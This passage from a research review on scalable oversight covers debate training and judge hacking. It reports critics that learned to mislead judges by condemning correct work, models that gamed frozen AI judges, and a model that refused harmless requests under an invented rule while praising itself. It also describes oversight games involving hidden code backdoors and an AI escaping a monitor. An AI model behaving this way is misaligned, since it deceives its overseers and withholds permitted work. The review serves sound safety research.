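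This may explain why accuracy under debate levelled off below the answer-key result, though Kenton and colleagues don't have a full explanation. The judge's work was also harder because only the final answer counted, so a judge that found a flaw in the reasoning still had to work out whether the answer was right.

### Better answers from a worse judge

A concurrent and much smaller experiment found that answers could improve even while the critic was misleading the judge. Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct was both proposer and critic on the harder problems in MATH, a standard set of competition math questions. One judge was the weaker Llama 3.1 8B, and the other was the same Qwen model. Every run used a single random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training.

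With the weaker judge, proposers trained by debate were more accurate than those trained with the judge alone, but less accurate than those trained with the answer key. With the equal judge, the methods gave similar results, because that judge classified solutions almost perfectly at the start and a critic could add very little.

The judge's own accuracy got worse, however. In the longest version of the debate, with a critique, a rebuttal and a closing reply from the critic, the weaker judge's accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mostly because it began to reject correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive terms. It sometimes agreed with the proposer at first, then argued against it in the closing reply, when the proposer could no longer respond. The same happened with the equal judge, but more slowly and less severely.

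Why did the proposer keep improving if the judge rejected so many of its correct solutions? The training method compared eight attempts at the same problem, and what counted was how an attempt's reward compared with the average. Suppose a share $p$ of attempts are correct, and the judge accepts correct ones with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$. On average, a correct attempt then beats the group by

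$$a-\bigl(pa+(1-p)b\bigr)=(1-p)(a-b)$$

The direction of learning depends on whether $a$ is larger than $b$, even if both are small. Here is an invented case in which 90% of solutions are correct:

| | Before the critic learns to sway the judge | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted ($a$) | 95% | 30% |
| Wrong solutions accepted ($b$) | 30% | 2% |
| Judge accuracy | 92.5% | 36.8% |
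| Difference ($a-b$) | 65 points | 28 points |

The judge is now wrong most of the time, but the proposer still earns more reward for correct solutions than for wrong ones. The proposer learns more slowly, though, and if the critic became equally effective against correct and wrong solutions, the reward would stop favouring correct ones. Falling judge accuracy can therefore be a warning sign before the answers get worse.

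The researchers traced the problem to the rules, which rewarded the critic only for rejections, gave it no reason to be honest, and always let it speak last. They proposed penalising critics for false criticisms, or having both sides write their closing statements at the same time, but weren't sure whether such fixes would last or whether new exploits would emerge. They also cautioned that they had spent more effort on the debate prompts than on those for the single-model comparison.

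### Why the two mathematics experiments disagree

The experiments conflict less than their headline results suggest, since in both, an unrestricted critic learned to sway the judge. Kenton and colleagues reported a stable judge only after they limited how much the critic could write. The Qwen critics could write up to 768 tokens a turn, roughly 550 words, several times the highest limit in the Gemini experiment.

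The difficulty of the problems probably mattered as well. Kenton and colleagues argue that the Qwen model had largely saturated its task, meaning it was already close to the best score it could get at both solving the problems and judging solutions. The short turns may have artificially lowered its accuracy.

A critic gains little from being honest on a saturated task. If 95% of solutions are correct, a critic that exposes every real error wins only 5% of debates, and it can win more only by getting the judge to reject correct work. Its influence is also more likely to do harm, as it is with any judge that is already very accurate. In the Gemini experiment, roughly a third of solutions were wrong at the start and a quarter at the peak, so the critic could win far more debates by finding real errors.

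The Gemini models were also more capable, and Kenton and colleagues trained all of their model's parameters. A stronger judge should be harder to sway, and the Qwen judge was indeed harder to sway than the Llama judge it replaced. But no one has tested the Gemini models on the easy problems, or the Qwen models with a strict word limit, so we don't know how much each difference contributed.

The single-seed results could also be partly due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain the judge's stability in Kenton and colleagues' results, because the four debate runs they pooled had similar outcomes despite different word limits and prompts.

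One difference remains between the Gemini and Qwen results. When the Gemini critic had no word limit, the proposer's accuracy collapsed, while the Qwen proposer kept improving despite its critic. The Qwen runs were short, at about 100 steps, and accuracy rose even in the runs without a critic. Training may have ended before the damage to the judge lowered the proposer's accuracy.

The word limit is the most likely main explanation, because removing it from the Gemini experiment was enough to bring the problem back. Saturation better explains why the Qwen critics turned to false criticism so quickly.

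### Does the critic need training?

Training two players takes a lot of compute, so it would help if a frozen critic worked as well as a trained one. Arcadia Alignment, a research group working on scalable oversight, studied whether it does, using best-of-N sampling in place of training. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the probability that the solution was correct.

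With all the scores in hand, the researchers could calculate what would happen under different amounts of pressure on each player. If they rank $N$ solutions from worst to best by the judge's score, best-of-$n$ selection picks the one at rank $k$ with probability

$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n$$

With 50 solutions and $n=10$, the top-ranked solution has an 18% chance of selection instead of 2%, and there is a 65% chance that the selected solution is one of the top five. For the critic, the calculation favours critiques that lower the judge's score most, so a solution does well only if the judge still scores it highly after seeing them.

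The main results cover 28 problems from three sets, chosen because the proposer usually got them wrong:

| Problems | Optimising the proposer against the judge alone | Adding a critic | Adding a rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | Win rate rose but accuracy fell | Accuracy improved | Accuracy improved further |
| ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) | Accuracy rose by about 20 points | Accuracy improved | Accuracy improved further |
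| miniF2F (formal proofs) | The judge was open to hacking | Accuracy improved | Accuracy fell |

Longer transcripts could have helped just by giving the models more time to think. To check this, the researchers gave the proposer a thinking budget as long as the longest debate. Debate still did better on the programming problems and puzzles, but extra thinking did better on the proofs.

Optimising the critic made almost no difference on average. It helped on five of the ten programming problems, because a stronger critic was more likely to find an input that made the program fail. It did harm on one problem, where even the best critic couldn't find such an input and selection rewarded something else. A follow-up analysis posted in the comments found that extra critiques helped mainly because the judge's scores averaged out over many of them. Favouring the harshest critiques added little, except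 on programming problems with a rebuttal.

Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary runs that training with a frozen critic worked no better than training without one. They consider it essential to train the critic alongside the proposer.

Both findings could hold, because Arcadia Alignment treats each problem separately. Its method can't show a proposer discovering a trick on one problem and using it on all the others. A proposer in training can do that, and a frozen critic never adapts. Such tricks also seem to carry over easily to new problems. Kenton and colleagues found that gains in the judge's approval carried over better than gains from training with the answer key. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, while mathematical skills are more specific.

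The prompts may also explain part of the difference. Arcadia Alignment forbade its critics to concede, so even an unoptimised critic attacked every solution, leaving less for optimisation to add. The study was also too small to detect a modest benefit, and Arcadia Alignment doesn't rule one out on harder problems or under greater pressure. Sampling looks like a useful low-compute way to discard bad debate rules, but a null result from it is weak evidence that critics don't need training.

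### Training that hardly changed the models

Prover-estimator debate is meant to solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. The prover splits its claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks the claim whose probability it thinks is most wrong, and the process repeats until a claim is simple enough to check. In theory, a prover can't gain from dishonesty if the estimator's probabilities are accurate and the prover must split its claims in a stable way.

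Guan and Hou trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to play this game on QuALITY questions. Larger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, checked the final claims. The estimator's penalty for giving probability $p$ to a claim was $(y-p)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. An estimator that always answers 50% receives a penalty of 0.25 each time.

Almost nothing improved. In the main runs, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its penalties fluctuated without a clear downward trend. The prover's average reward was usually negative. In a sample transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model, the smaller claims were barely related to the original one, and the estimator's probabilities stayed close to 50%.

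Guan and Hou call the failure structural and don't regard it as a refutation of the method. They argue that models can't necessarily learn from incentives that work in theory. Their results fit a simpler explanation at least as well, that the models were too weak and trained too little. The 1-billion-parameter prover received only about 20 updates, and a measure of how far its behaviour had moved from the original model stayed almost flat. If it hardly changed, it can't have learned to exploit the estimator much.

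The larger models also failed to learn, but 8 billion parameters is still small for splitting up arguments about a long story. That run took four days to complete 120 iterations. Guan and Hou list model size and computing power among their study's limitations. They recommend first making sure the final checks are reliable, then training the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate, and only then training both players together.

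## Is it the judge's ability or the gap that decides whether oversight fails?

The evidence suggests that whether oversight fails depends more on the judge's ability than on the gap between the judge and the model, but nearly all of it comes from judges that were at least roughly as capable as the models they judged. Scalable oversight is meant for much weaker judges, and researchers have hardly tested the question with them.

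Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, contrasts two accounts. On the gap account, oversight fails because the overseen model is too far ahead of its judge, so what counts is $D-J$. On the judge account, it fails because the judge is poor in absolute terms, so what counts is $J$. They lead to different expectations about the future:

| What happens | Risk on the gap account | Risk on the judge account |
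|---|---|---|
| Judge and model improve equally | Stays the same | Falls |
| Both improve, the model faster | Rises | Falls |
| The model improves and the judge does not | Rises | Stays the same |

The last row describes unaided human judges, whose ability changes little while models improve.

Kenton and colleagues lean towards the gap account, since they describe judge hacking as a problem that gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model in training. Their weakened judge was hacked faster, but both accounts predict this because weakening a judge also widens the gap. The gap in both accounts is between a judge and a model that gains by misleading it. Other gaps can help, since judges in the proposer-critic experiments benefited only from critics that were clearly better than they were at checking solutions.

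### Four oversight games

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* describes the gap mathematically, based on games that MIT researchers had 14 language models play against each other. In each game, one model oversees and the other tries to get past it. The researchers gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role, and measured its general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

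| Game | Overseen side | Overseer | Effect of greater general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | One secret killer among six players | Five villagers who try to vote the killer out | Both sides improved, overseers faster |
| Debate | Two debaters defending opposite answers | A judge | Judges improved, debaters did not |
| Backdoor Code | A programmer hiding a fault in working code | A code reviewer | The programmer improved much faster than the reviewer |
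| Wargames | An AI trying to escape from a fictional company | A monitoring AI | Monitors improved, escapers hardly did |

The researchers expected skill at any game to follow a curve with three parts. A model below some level of general ability $g_1$ can't play properly, so its rating is flat. Above that level its rating rises with slope $m$, until at $g_2$ it plays as well as the game allows and the curve is flat again:

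$$E(g)=\begin{cases}E_1 & g\le g_1\\ E_1+m(g-g_1) & g_1<g<g_2\\ E_2 & g\ge g_2\end{cases}$$

A toy game showed all three parts. Two players take turns counting to 21, each saying the next one to four numbers, and whoever says 21 wins. Weak models made illegal moves, and the strongest played perfectly.

In Backdoor Code, the stronger programmer models won more often because more of their faults worked, although they were no better at hiding faults from a given reviewer. Weaker models often failed to write a program that passed the ordinary tests and misbehaved only on the chosen input.

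### The formula has room for both accounts

Suppose an overseer has general ability $g$ and the overseen model is $\Delta$ points above it. If both are on the sloping part of their curves, with slopes $m_G$ for the overseer and $m_H$ for the overseen model, the overseer's lead in the game's own ratings is

$$L=b+(m_G-m_H)\,g-m_H\,\Delta$$

Here $b$ is a constant that reflects which role is easier. The overseer succeeds with probability $1/(1+10^{-L/400})$.

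If the slopes $m_G$ and $m_H$ are equal, the overseer's ability $g$ drops out and success depends only on the gap $\Delta$. If $m_H$ is zero, the gap drops out and success depends only on the overseer's ability. The debate game was close to the second case, so for debate, the study that Wang cites for the gap account supports the judge account. In Backdoor Code, the reviewers hardly improved, so $m_G$ is close to zero and success depends mostly on the overseen model's own ability, $g+\Delta$.

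The slopes also determine what happens when both sides improve together. Suppose an overseer succeeds half the time, and both it and the model it oversees gain 200 points of general ability, leaving the gap in general ability unchanged. If the slopes are 1 for the overseer and 0.5 for the overseen model, the overseer ends up 100 points ahead at oversight and its success rate rises to 64%. If they are 0.25 and 1, it ends up 150 points behind and its success rate falls to 30%.

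### Overseeing in steps

The MIT researchers then asked whether a chain of overseers could bridge a large gap. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed. With $n$ equal steps, both slopes equal to 1, and a game that gives the overseer a 400-point advantage when the two sides are equally able, the chance of success is

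$$p(n)=\left(1+10^{(\Delta/n-400)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

For gaps of 400 and 800 points, this gives:

| Steps | 400-point gap | 800-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 58% | 25% |
| 3 | 56% | 32% |
| 4 | 52% | 33% |

Each added step in the chain makes the individual steps easier but adds another chance to fail. Two steps work best for the smaller gap. Four work best for the larger gap, but that chain still fails two times in three.

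In the researchers' numerical examples, success stayed below 52% when the target was 400 points above the first overseer, and fell further for stronger targets. They considered only equally spaced steps and note that other strategies might do better. The figures are extrapolations, because the 14 models had Arena ratings from 1103 to 1377, so no two were more than 274 points apart. The formula also treats a model that has passed one step as fully trustworthy in the next. If an overseer wrongly passes a model and nobody notices, every later verdict depends on that model.

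### What the debate game leaves out

The debate game uses much the same procedure as the earlier experiments with prompted debaters, but the overseen side's goal differs from that in the other three games. In Mafia, for example, the killer wins by deceiving the villagers. The overseen side in debate consists of two models working against each other, so its flat score is unsurprising. A stronger model might still be better at getting a judge to accept its own wrong solution, which is what an overseer of real work would have to prevent. The researchers also leave out the possibility that two advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

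The debaters were prompted rather than trained to win, and each of the four question sets contributed only 20 questions. The pattern also wasn't uniform, since on BoolQ neither judges nor debaters improved much with general ability.

### Solvers and checkers without training

A simpler way to separate the two accounts is to have many models check one another's answers. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this with 15 models and 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Each model checked the solutions of all the others.

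Checkers caught far fewer errors when the solver was stronger, though they accepted right answers only slightly more often. This is evidence against a strict version of the judge account, which predicts that a given judge will do equally well whichever solver it is judging. Problem difficulty had no consistent effect on how many errors the checkers caught, so the drop is probably not explained by strong solvers erring mainly on harder problems. Difficulty mostly affected whether checkers recognised right answers.

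The checker's ability also mattered, but how much depended on the difficulty of the problem. On problems of medium difficulty, checkers improved steadily as their own problem-solving ability rose. On easy problems, greater ability made little difference, and on hard ones it helped only past a threshold. When the solver was strong, GPT-4o as the checker sometimes improved the final selection of answers no more than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B did.

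A judge may trail a stronger model by less at checking solutions than at solving problems. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems step by step. The models' verdicts agreed with human annotators more often than their steps had been correct, and the paper concludes that a checker may not need to be as powerful as the solver. This is weak evidence, however, because it shows only that these models did better than they would have by approving every step.

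None of these solvers was learning from the verdicts, and different factors may decide how quickly a model in training exploits a judge's weaknesses.

### Twelve pairings under training

Wang trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school mathematics against frozen AI judges, in 12 pairings of model and judge. The judge saw a problem and a solution but no answer key, and it answered without reasoning first. Its preference for "Yes" over "No" was the reward.

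Wang measured judge quality before training by AUC, the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A judge that guesses has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. The depth of judge hacking was

$$h=\frac{F-F_0}{1-F_0}$$

where $F_0$ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted before training and $F$ the share it accepted later. The 3-billion-parameter judge, for example, accepted 27% of the smaller model's wrong answers at first and 86% after 100 steps, which gives a depth of about 0.8.

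The gap was a measure of the judge's lead, $\operatorname{logit}(\text{AUC})-\operatorname{logit}(\text{accuracy})$, with accuracy being the share of problems the model solved before training and $\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. In two pairs of cells that Wang specified in advance, the judge with the larger lead was the worse judge:

| Pair | Model | Judge | Judge's lead | Steps until $h$ reached 0.5 | Later depth |
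|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5B | 3B | 2.40 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 1.5B | 7B | 1.49 | 90 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.5B | 1.5B | 1.76 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.5B | 3B | 0.99 | 37 | 0.65 |

If the gap decides whether oversight fails, oversight by the judge with the larger lead should have lasted at least as long as oversight by the other judge. In both pairs, it failed sooner and to a greater extent.

Comparing the two models against the same judge leads to a similar conclusion. The larger model was closer to the judge in ability, so under the gap account it should have fooled the judge sooner. It took as long or longer with three of the four judges that faced both models. It was faster only against the 7B judge, which it fooled in about 90 steps, compared with an estimated 192 for the smaller model, and that difference nearly vanished when Wang set the threshold at 0.3 instead of 0.5.

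Across all 12 cells, hacking tended to be shallower when the judge was better. The rank correlation between the judge's AUC and the depth of hacking was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The correlation between the judge's lead and the depth of hacking was −0.30, with an interval that included zero.

The models did not get better at mathematics in the process. No cell's average accuracy on new problems rose by more than four points, while training the larger model with an answer key raised its accuracy by about five. The accepted errors were mostly ordinary mistakes, fluently written. In one, the model worked out three quantities correctly, then added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

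### Why twelve cells cannot settle it

Wang could not show that the two correlations differ, although they look quite different, because the interval for the difference ran from −0.95 to 0. The main problem is that the design makes AUC and the judge's lead rise and fall together in most of the data. The lead is the judge's AUC on the logit scale minus a fixed number for each model, and there were only two models. The 12 cells also share judges and models, so they provide less information than 12 independent results would.

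Only one judge was smaller than the model it judged, and it was barely weaker, solving 58.5% of the problems compared with the model's 61%. Its results showed no sign of a gap effect, but the judge in the comparison cell had already reached a depth of 0.97, which left almost no room for a worse result. So the experiment tests the gap account mainly where the judge is stronger than the model, and a gap could still matter a great deal when the judge is weaker.

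Size is also an inadequate measure of a judge's ability. Within each family of models, the larger judge was harder to fool, but among judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the depth was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo. A decisive experiment would pair each of many judges with several models of different strengths, and would include some judges clearly weaker than the models in training.

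### A limit set by the model's own mistakes

Neither account mentions how often the overseen model is wrong, which limits how much a judge can overrate it. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, derives the limit from the two kinds of error a judge can make. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy, $u$ the share of its wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $v$ the share of its right answers that the judge rejects. The judge's acceptance rate exceeds the model's accuracy by

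$$a(1-v)+(1-a)u-a=(1-a)u-av\le 1-a$$

A model that is right 90% of the time can therefore never appear more than 10 points better than it is. Zhou trained Qwen3 models on their own verdicts and compared this limit with the result:

| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible overrating | Observed overrating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, mathematics, reasoning suppressed | 21% | 79 points | 74 points |
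| 8B, mathematics, reasoning suppressed | 32% | 68 points | 62 points |
| 4B, mathematics, reasoning allowed | 84% | 16 points | 9 points |
| 4B, common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 89% | 11 points | −4 points |

The limit follows from arithmetic and would hold for any judge. The empirical finding is that where the model was often wrong, training used up most of its room to hack the judge. On a fixed task, then, a model has less room to hack its judge as it improves, which is the opposite of what the gap account suggests. This is only partly reassuring, because developers also give better models harder work, where they will again make many mistakes.

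In the first row, the judge didn't lack ability either. The same 4B model solved 93% of these problems when it could reason and did not see a proposed answer. Yet after training it accepted 91% of the wrong answers it was shown. A 14B judge from the same family still accepted 77%. Requiring three judges from different families to agree lowered the figure only to 55%.

Changing the procedure helped far more than changing the judge. The 4B judge accepted 72% of wrong answers when it was merely told to recompute the solution, but 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one. A judge that commits to an independent answer and accepts only exact matches will accept a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate.

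This second limit fits the view that the judge's ability decides whether oversight fails, but it applies to judges that can solve the problem, and scalable oversight is needed when they can't. Gemini 3 Flash could solve few of the abstract puzzles, so it would have rejected most correct solutions if it had accepted only those that matched its own. Zhou found the same difficulty in a programming test that selected the judge's favourite of 16 programs. Committing to their own solutions first helped the larger judges, but it made a 1.7B judge overrate the selected programs by 64 points instead of 59, because its own solutions were mostly wrong.

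### Better judges and a different kind of failure

A more careful judge may also fail in a way that is harder to detect. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied open-ended tasks, such as essay writing, that have no answer key. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others, trained on the large model's written reasoning, reasoned first. Each judge then supplied the reward for training other models.

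Oversight failed with every judge that didn't reason. The model's reward rose almost to the maximum while its score from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, raised the peak of that score and delayed its decline but did not prevent it.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the score from gpt-oss-120b also kept rising, but Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that the higher scores were misleading. In the case they examined most closely, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had learned to decline harmless requests, invent a rule to justify this, and praise its own response. Both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b rewarded this behavior. So did GPT-4.1 on a separate public benchmark, where it preferred the Llama model's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

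The gap can't easily explain this result, because the Llama model was weaker than both of the large judges it deceived. The judge's ability can't easily explain it either, if ability means the judge's score on a test before training. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b, the 14B judge that didn't reason scored 87.8, slightly higher than the 4B judge that did (85.9). A 4B judge that learned to reason without seeing the large model's reasoning scored almost the same (85.1), but models trained against it failed in the familiar way.

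One plausible explanation is that judges trained on the large model's reasoning also inherited its blind spots, so a model that learned to exploit the small judge would exploit the large one as well. Developers often check a training judge against a stronger evaluator. This check would have exposed the problem with the judges that didn't reason, but the better judges agreed with the stronger evaluator, and only people who read the outputs could see that the model was refusing to do the work.

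## What can research on small models show about oversight of larger ones?

Research on small models can show how an oversight method fails, and it takes little enough compute to repeat many times. It is worse at showing that a method will keep working, because a stronger model may find ways to mislead its judge that a weaker one can't. Most experiments that trained models to debate used small or mid-sized models, so it matters a good deal how well their results apply to larger ones.

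### Anthropic's case for strong models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues for doing safety research on the strongest models and calls this a major reason the company exists. Anthropic accepts that small models could in principle be enough for useful safety research, but doesn't believe they are. It expects some of the most serious problems to arise only in systems near human level. It also writes that methods such as debate "can only work on large models", so they can't be developed on small ones. Finally, it wants to know how safety methods change as models grow.

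Anthropic admits that if safety research needs the most capable models, safety-minded companies have a reason to build them, which could speed up the development they worry about.

Some of the evidence supports Anthropic's claim about debate. The NYU team began with human debaters because the models of the time were unreliable, and the small Llama models that Guan and Hou trained barely learned their game. But small models keep improving. In 2023, the judge had already seen about a third of the text GPT-4 quoted in debates. By 2026, Qwen3.5-35B, which anyone can download, was making good use of a critic on programming problems. Anthropic's claim may have been true of small models in 2023 but may not be true of today's.

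Anthropic also planned to train traits such as deception into small models too weak to be dangerous, study those traits in isolation, and measure how they vary with scale. This plan makes sense only if some of what researchers learn from small models holds for large ones.

### What cheap experiments can do

Two training runs with identical settings but different random seeds can produce different results. Suppose final accuracy typically varies by two percentage points between runs. Researchers would then need about 16 runs with debate and 16 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point advantage for debate. Kenton and colleagues measured an advantage of about that size in competition mathematics, with four runs of debate and three of the alternative. If a small model costs a hundredth as much to train, the same budget covers a hundred times as many runs, which makes the standard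 error ten times smaller.

Crossed designs, which pair every model with every judge to separate the judge's ability from the capability gap, need even more runs. Six models, six judges and five seeds require 180 runs. Wang could run 12 pairings because the models being trained had at most 1.5 billion parameters.

We could learn little about overseeing large models from small ones if the two learned in completely different ways. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a model strongly optimised against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent that source is, will find and exploit its flaws unless something in the training prevents this. The results so far fit their suspicion. Wang's half-billion-parameter model learned to fool its judges, and so did the far more capable Gemini model. The critics in both the Qwen and the Gemini experiments learned to sway the judge with bad arguments.

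The paper on the Qwen experiment also distinguishes a training run's starting point from its rules. The starting point includes the prompts and the original model. The rules determine who speaks when and what earns a reward. The paper predicts that lessons about the rules will hold up better in larger runs, since long training may erase the effects of the starting point. In the Gemini experiment, critics given two opposite prompts did end up behaving the same way.

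I therefore expect a small model's failure to carry over to larger models when the incentives cause it. A critic rewarded only for rejections has a reason to condemn everything, and a more capable critic should be better at it. A failure caused by incompetence is less informative. Gemma-3-4B favoured whichever side spoke first, but stronger judges may not. Success on a small model is also weak evidence that a method will work on larger ones, because the small model may not have found a way to exploit it.

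Geoffrey Irving, first author of the 2018 debate proposal, described the risk of training against an opponent of fixed strength in an August 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. A Go program trained this way learns moves that exploit its opponent, then loses badly to a strong player. Irving noticed the same thing in his own amateur play after too many games against weak opponents. In debate training, the two debaters can improve together, but the judge usually stays fixed, so they can still learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

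### Standing in for a stronger model

Nobody can yet test people overseeing an AI that surpasses them at everything. Experimenters therefore create an artificial gap, and they often replace training with something cheaper:

| Substitute | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding a text from the judge | The debaters know something the judge doesn't | Any advantage in reasoning |
| Using an older or smaller model as the judge | A difference in many abilities at once | Control over how large the gap is on a given question |
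| Limiting the judge's reasoning | The judge can't solve the problem alone | The ignorance of a truly weaker judge |
| Shortening the overseen model's reasoning | There are mistakes for the judge to catch | The kind of mistake a strong model makes at its limit |
| Best-of-N in place of training | Some pressure to persuade the judge | Tricks the original model would almost never produce |

Carro and colleagues used a debater that ranked above its judges on public leaderboards, rather than giving the debater a text hidden from the judges. They chose this because a leaderboard gap covers many abilities, including persuasion, while a hidden text creates only a gap in information. They acknowledge that the measure is limited, since a model can rank lower and still know the answers to the questions in the experiment. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the judges, was right 93% of the time before it read any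 debate, so it needed little help from a stronger model.

Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by limiting its reasoning, but it still had the mathematical knowledge to recognise a good argument. It was like a doctor given thirty seconds per patient, who will make mistakes but not the same ones as a layperson. An overseer judging work beyond its understanding may lack the knowledge to recognise a good argument at all.

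The judge and the debaters also often come from the same family of models. A reader of the forum post by Elasky and colleagues pointed out that this could affect the results in either direction, because a judge might follow arguments from a related model more easily, but a critic might miss the same errors as the judge. Elasky and colleagues thought the second effect was more likely and planned to test pairs from different families. A human judge would be less likely to miss the same errors as the AI, but might find its arguments harder to follow.

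Shortening the overseen model's reasoning makes it fail more often, as it did in Zhou's mathematics experiments. The trouble is that a rushed model makes careless slips, and another copy of the model can easily spot them. Suppose a critic catches 90% of slips but only 30% of errors that come from a misconception, because it tends to share the misconception:

| | Share of errors that are slips | Share of errors the critic catches |
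|---|---|---|
| Model with shortened reasoning | 90% | 84% |
| Model with full reasoning | 20% | 42% |

Both rows use the same critic. In this invented example, an experiment with the handicapped model would make it look twice as useful as it would be in practice.

Best-of-N falls short of training by an amount we can estimate. A common measure of how far a model's outputs have moved from where they began is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For best-of-N sampling, it is at most

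$$\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

Sixteen drafts give a value of about 1.8, and reaching 10 would take roughly 60,000 drafts per turn. Reinforcement learning can go further than that. The Qwen experiment also tested another low-compute substitute for training, in which the model adapts within its prompt while its weights stay the same. The debaters reasoned openly about how to persuade the judge, but the results seemed different from what the researchers expected real training to produce.

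### When the questions become too easy

Debate experiments need questions with known answers, so researchers can tell whether the judge was right. They also need questions that the overseen model sometimes gets wrong. As models improve, questions that meet both conditions become scarce.

Elasky and colleagues ran into this problem repeatedly. They dropped ZebraLogic and Knights and Knaves (two sets of logic puzzles), the programming problems in HumanEval+, and the original ARC-AGI puzzles because their models already solved nearly every problem whose listed answer was correct. They also dropped BigCodeBench, APPS and Omni-MATH because the answer keys contained too many errors. They kept a set of olympiad problems, but had to correct its answer key first.

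Saturation makes errors in the key more harmful. Suppose the key is wrong for 3% of problems, so that a right solution to one of them counts as wrong, and wrong solutions always count as wrong:

| Model's true accuracy | Solutions marked wrong | Share of those that are actually right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 41.8% | 4% |
| 95% | 7.9% | 36% |
| 99% | 4.0% | 75% |

With the 95%-accurate model, a perfect judge would appear to accept more than a third of wrong solutions. A researcher might then conclude that debate had failed, when errors in the answer key caused the result.

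Stronger models also leave fewer mistakes to study. On the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a model that solves 62.5% leaves 45 wrong solutions, while one that solves 95% leaves six. If the judge accepts half of the wrong solutions, the standard error of that share grows from about 7 percentage points to about 20. The experiment would need many more puzzles to measure the same effect, and people have to write and check each one.

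The obvious response is to use harder questions. Khan and colleagues switched to GPQA for this reason in 2023, but GPT-4 knew too little at the time to argue its case well. Questions are useful only if the debaters understand them but don't always get them right, and which questions qualify changes with every new model. The other response is to handicap the model, which has the drawbacks described above.

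For tasks without an answer key, such as judging the quality of a piece of writing, Kenton and colleagues suggest training smaller models and using the verdicts of a stronger AI judge, kept out of the training, in place of correct answers. This can't work for the strongest model, because no stronger judge is available. The method also assumes that tricks that work on the training judge don't work on the stronger one. But in the experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues, a small Llama model that learned to fool its training judge also fooled gpt-oss-120b.

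### Rented models, open models and a laboratory's own

Anthropic argued in a footnote to its 2023 statement that renting access to a large model through an API, which lets outside programs send it prompts, isn't enough for safety research. It said a laboratory had to develop its own systems to do fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and research on a model's inner workings.

Outside groups have done much of the work on prompted debate using models they pay to use, and this doesn't cost much. Jiang and colleagues list prices of $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 and $0.15 for GPT-4o-mini. If each debate transcript had 3,000 tokens, reading transcripts for all 620 of their cases would cost about $56 with GPT-4 and 28 cents with GPT-4o-mini. Price is also a poor guide to ability. GPT-4, which served as a judge, cost 12 times as much per input token as GPT-4o, the newer model whose arguments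 it judged.

Training has also become easier for outside researchers. The NYU team trained Llama 3 8B, and Wang trained even smaller open models. The Qwen experiment used Tinker, a service that lets researchers train open models on rented computers. The commenter who called Elasky and colleagues' format a scaffolded grader also suggested using Tinker for proper self-play. Elasky and colleagues, who had received API credits from Tinker's maker, Thinking Machines, warn that their planned training runs might be expensive. Anthropic's footnote is partly out of date, because outside researchers can now do fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as long as the model's weights are public.

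Some experiments still depend on a company's cooperation. Khan's team could not find a leading laboratory that offered a capable model without honesty training. Finding errors in ChatGPT's training data with OpenAI's critic models required access to that data. Most outsiders also cannot run reinforcement learning on a leading company's strongest models.

Laboratories haven't always used their advantage to test the strongest models, however. Google DeepMind's access gave it control over its 2026 debate training and enough computing power for repeated runs, but it used a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. A few months earlier, Elasky and colleagues, working outside any large laboratory, had run debates with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer and more capable Google model.

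### How far the published experiments lag

On 3 December 2026, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, named OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model and mentioned still using Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes. No published debate or assisted-judging experiment appears to have used either of them. The main experiments of 2026 used these models:

| Study | Month in 2026 | Models that argued | Trained to debate? |
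|---|---|---|---|
| Elasky and colleagues | June | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and open models | No |
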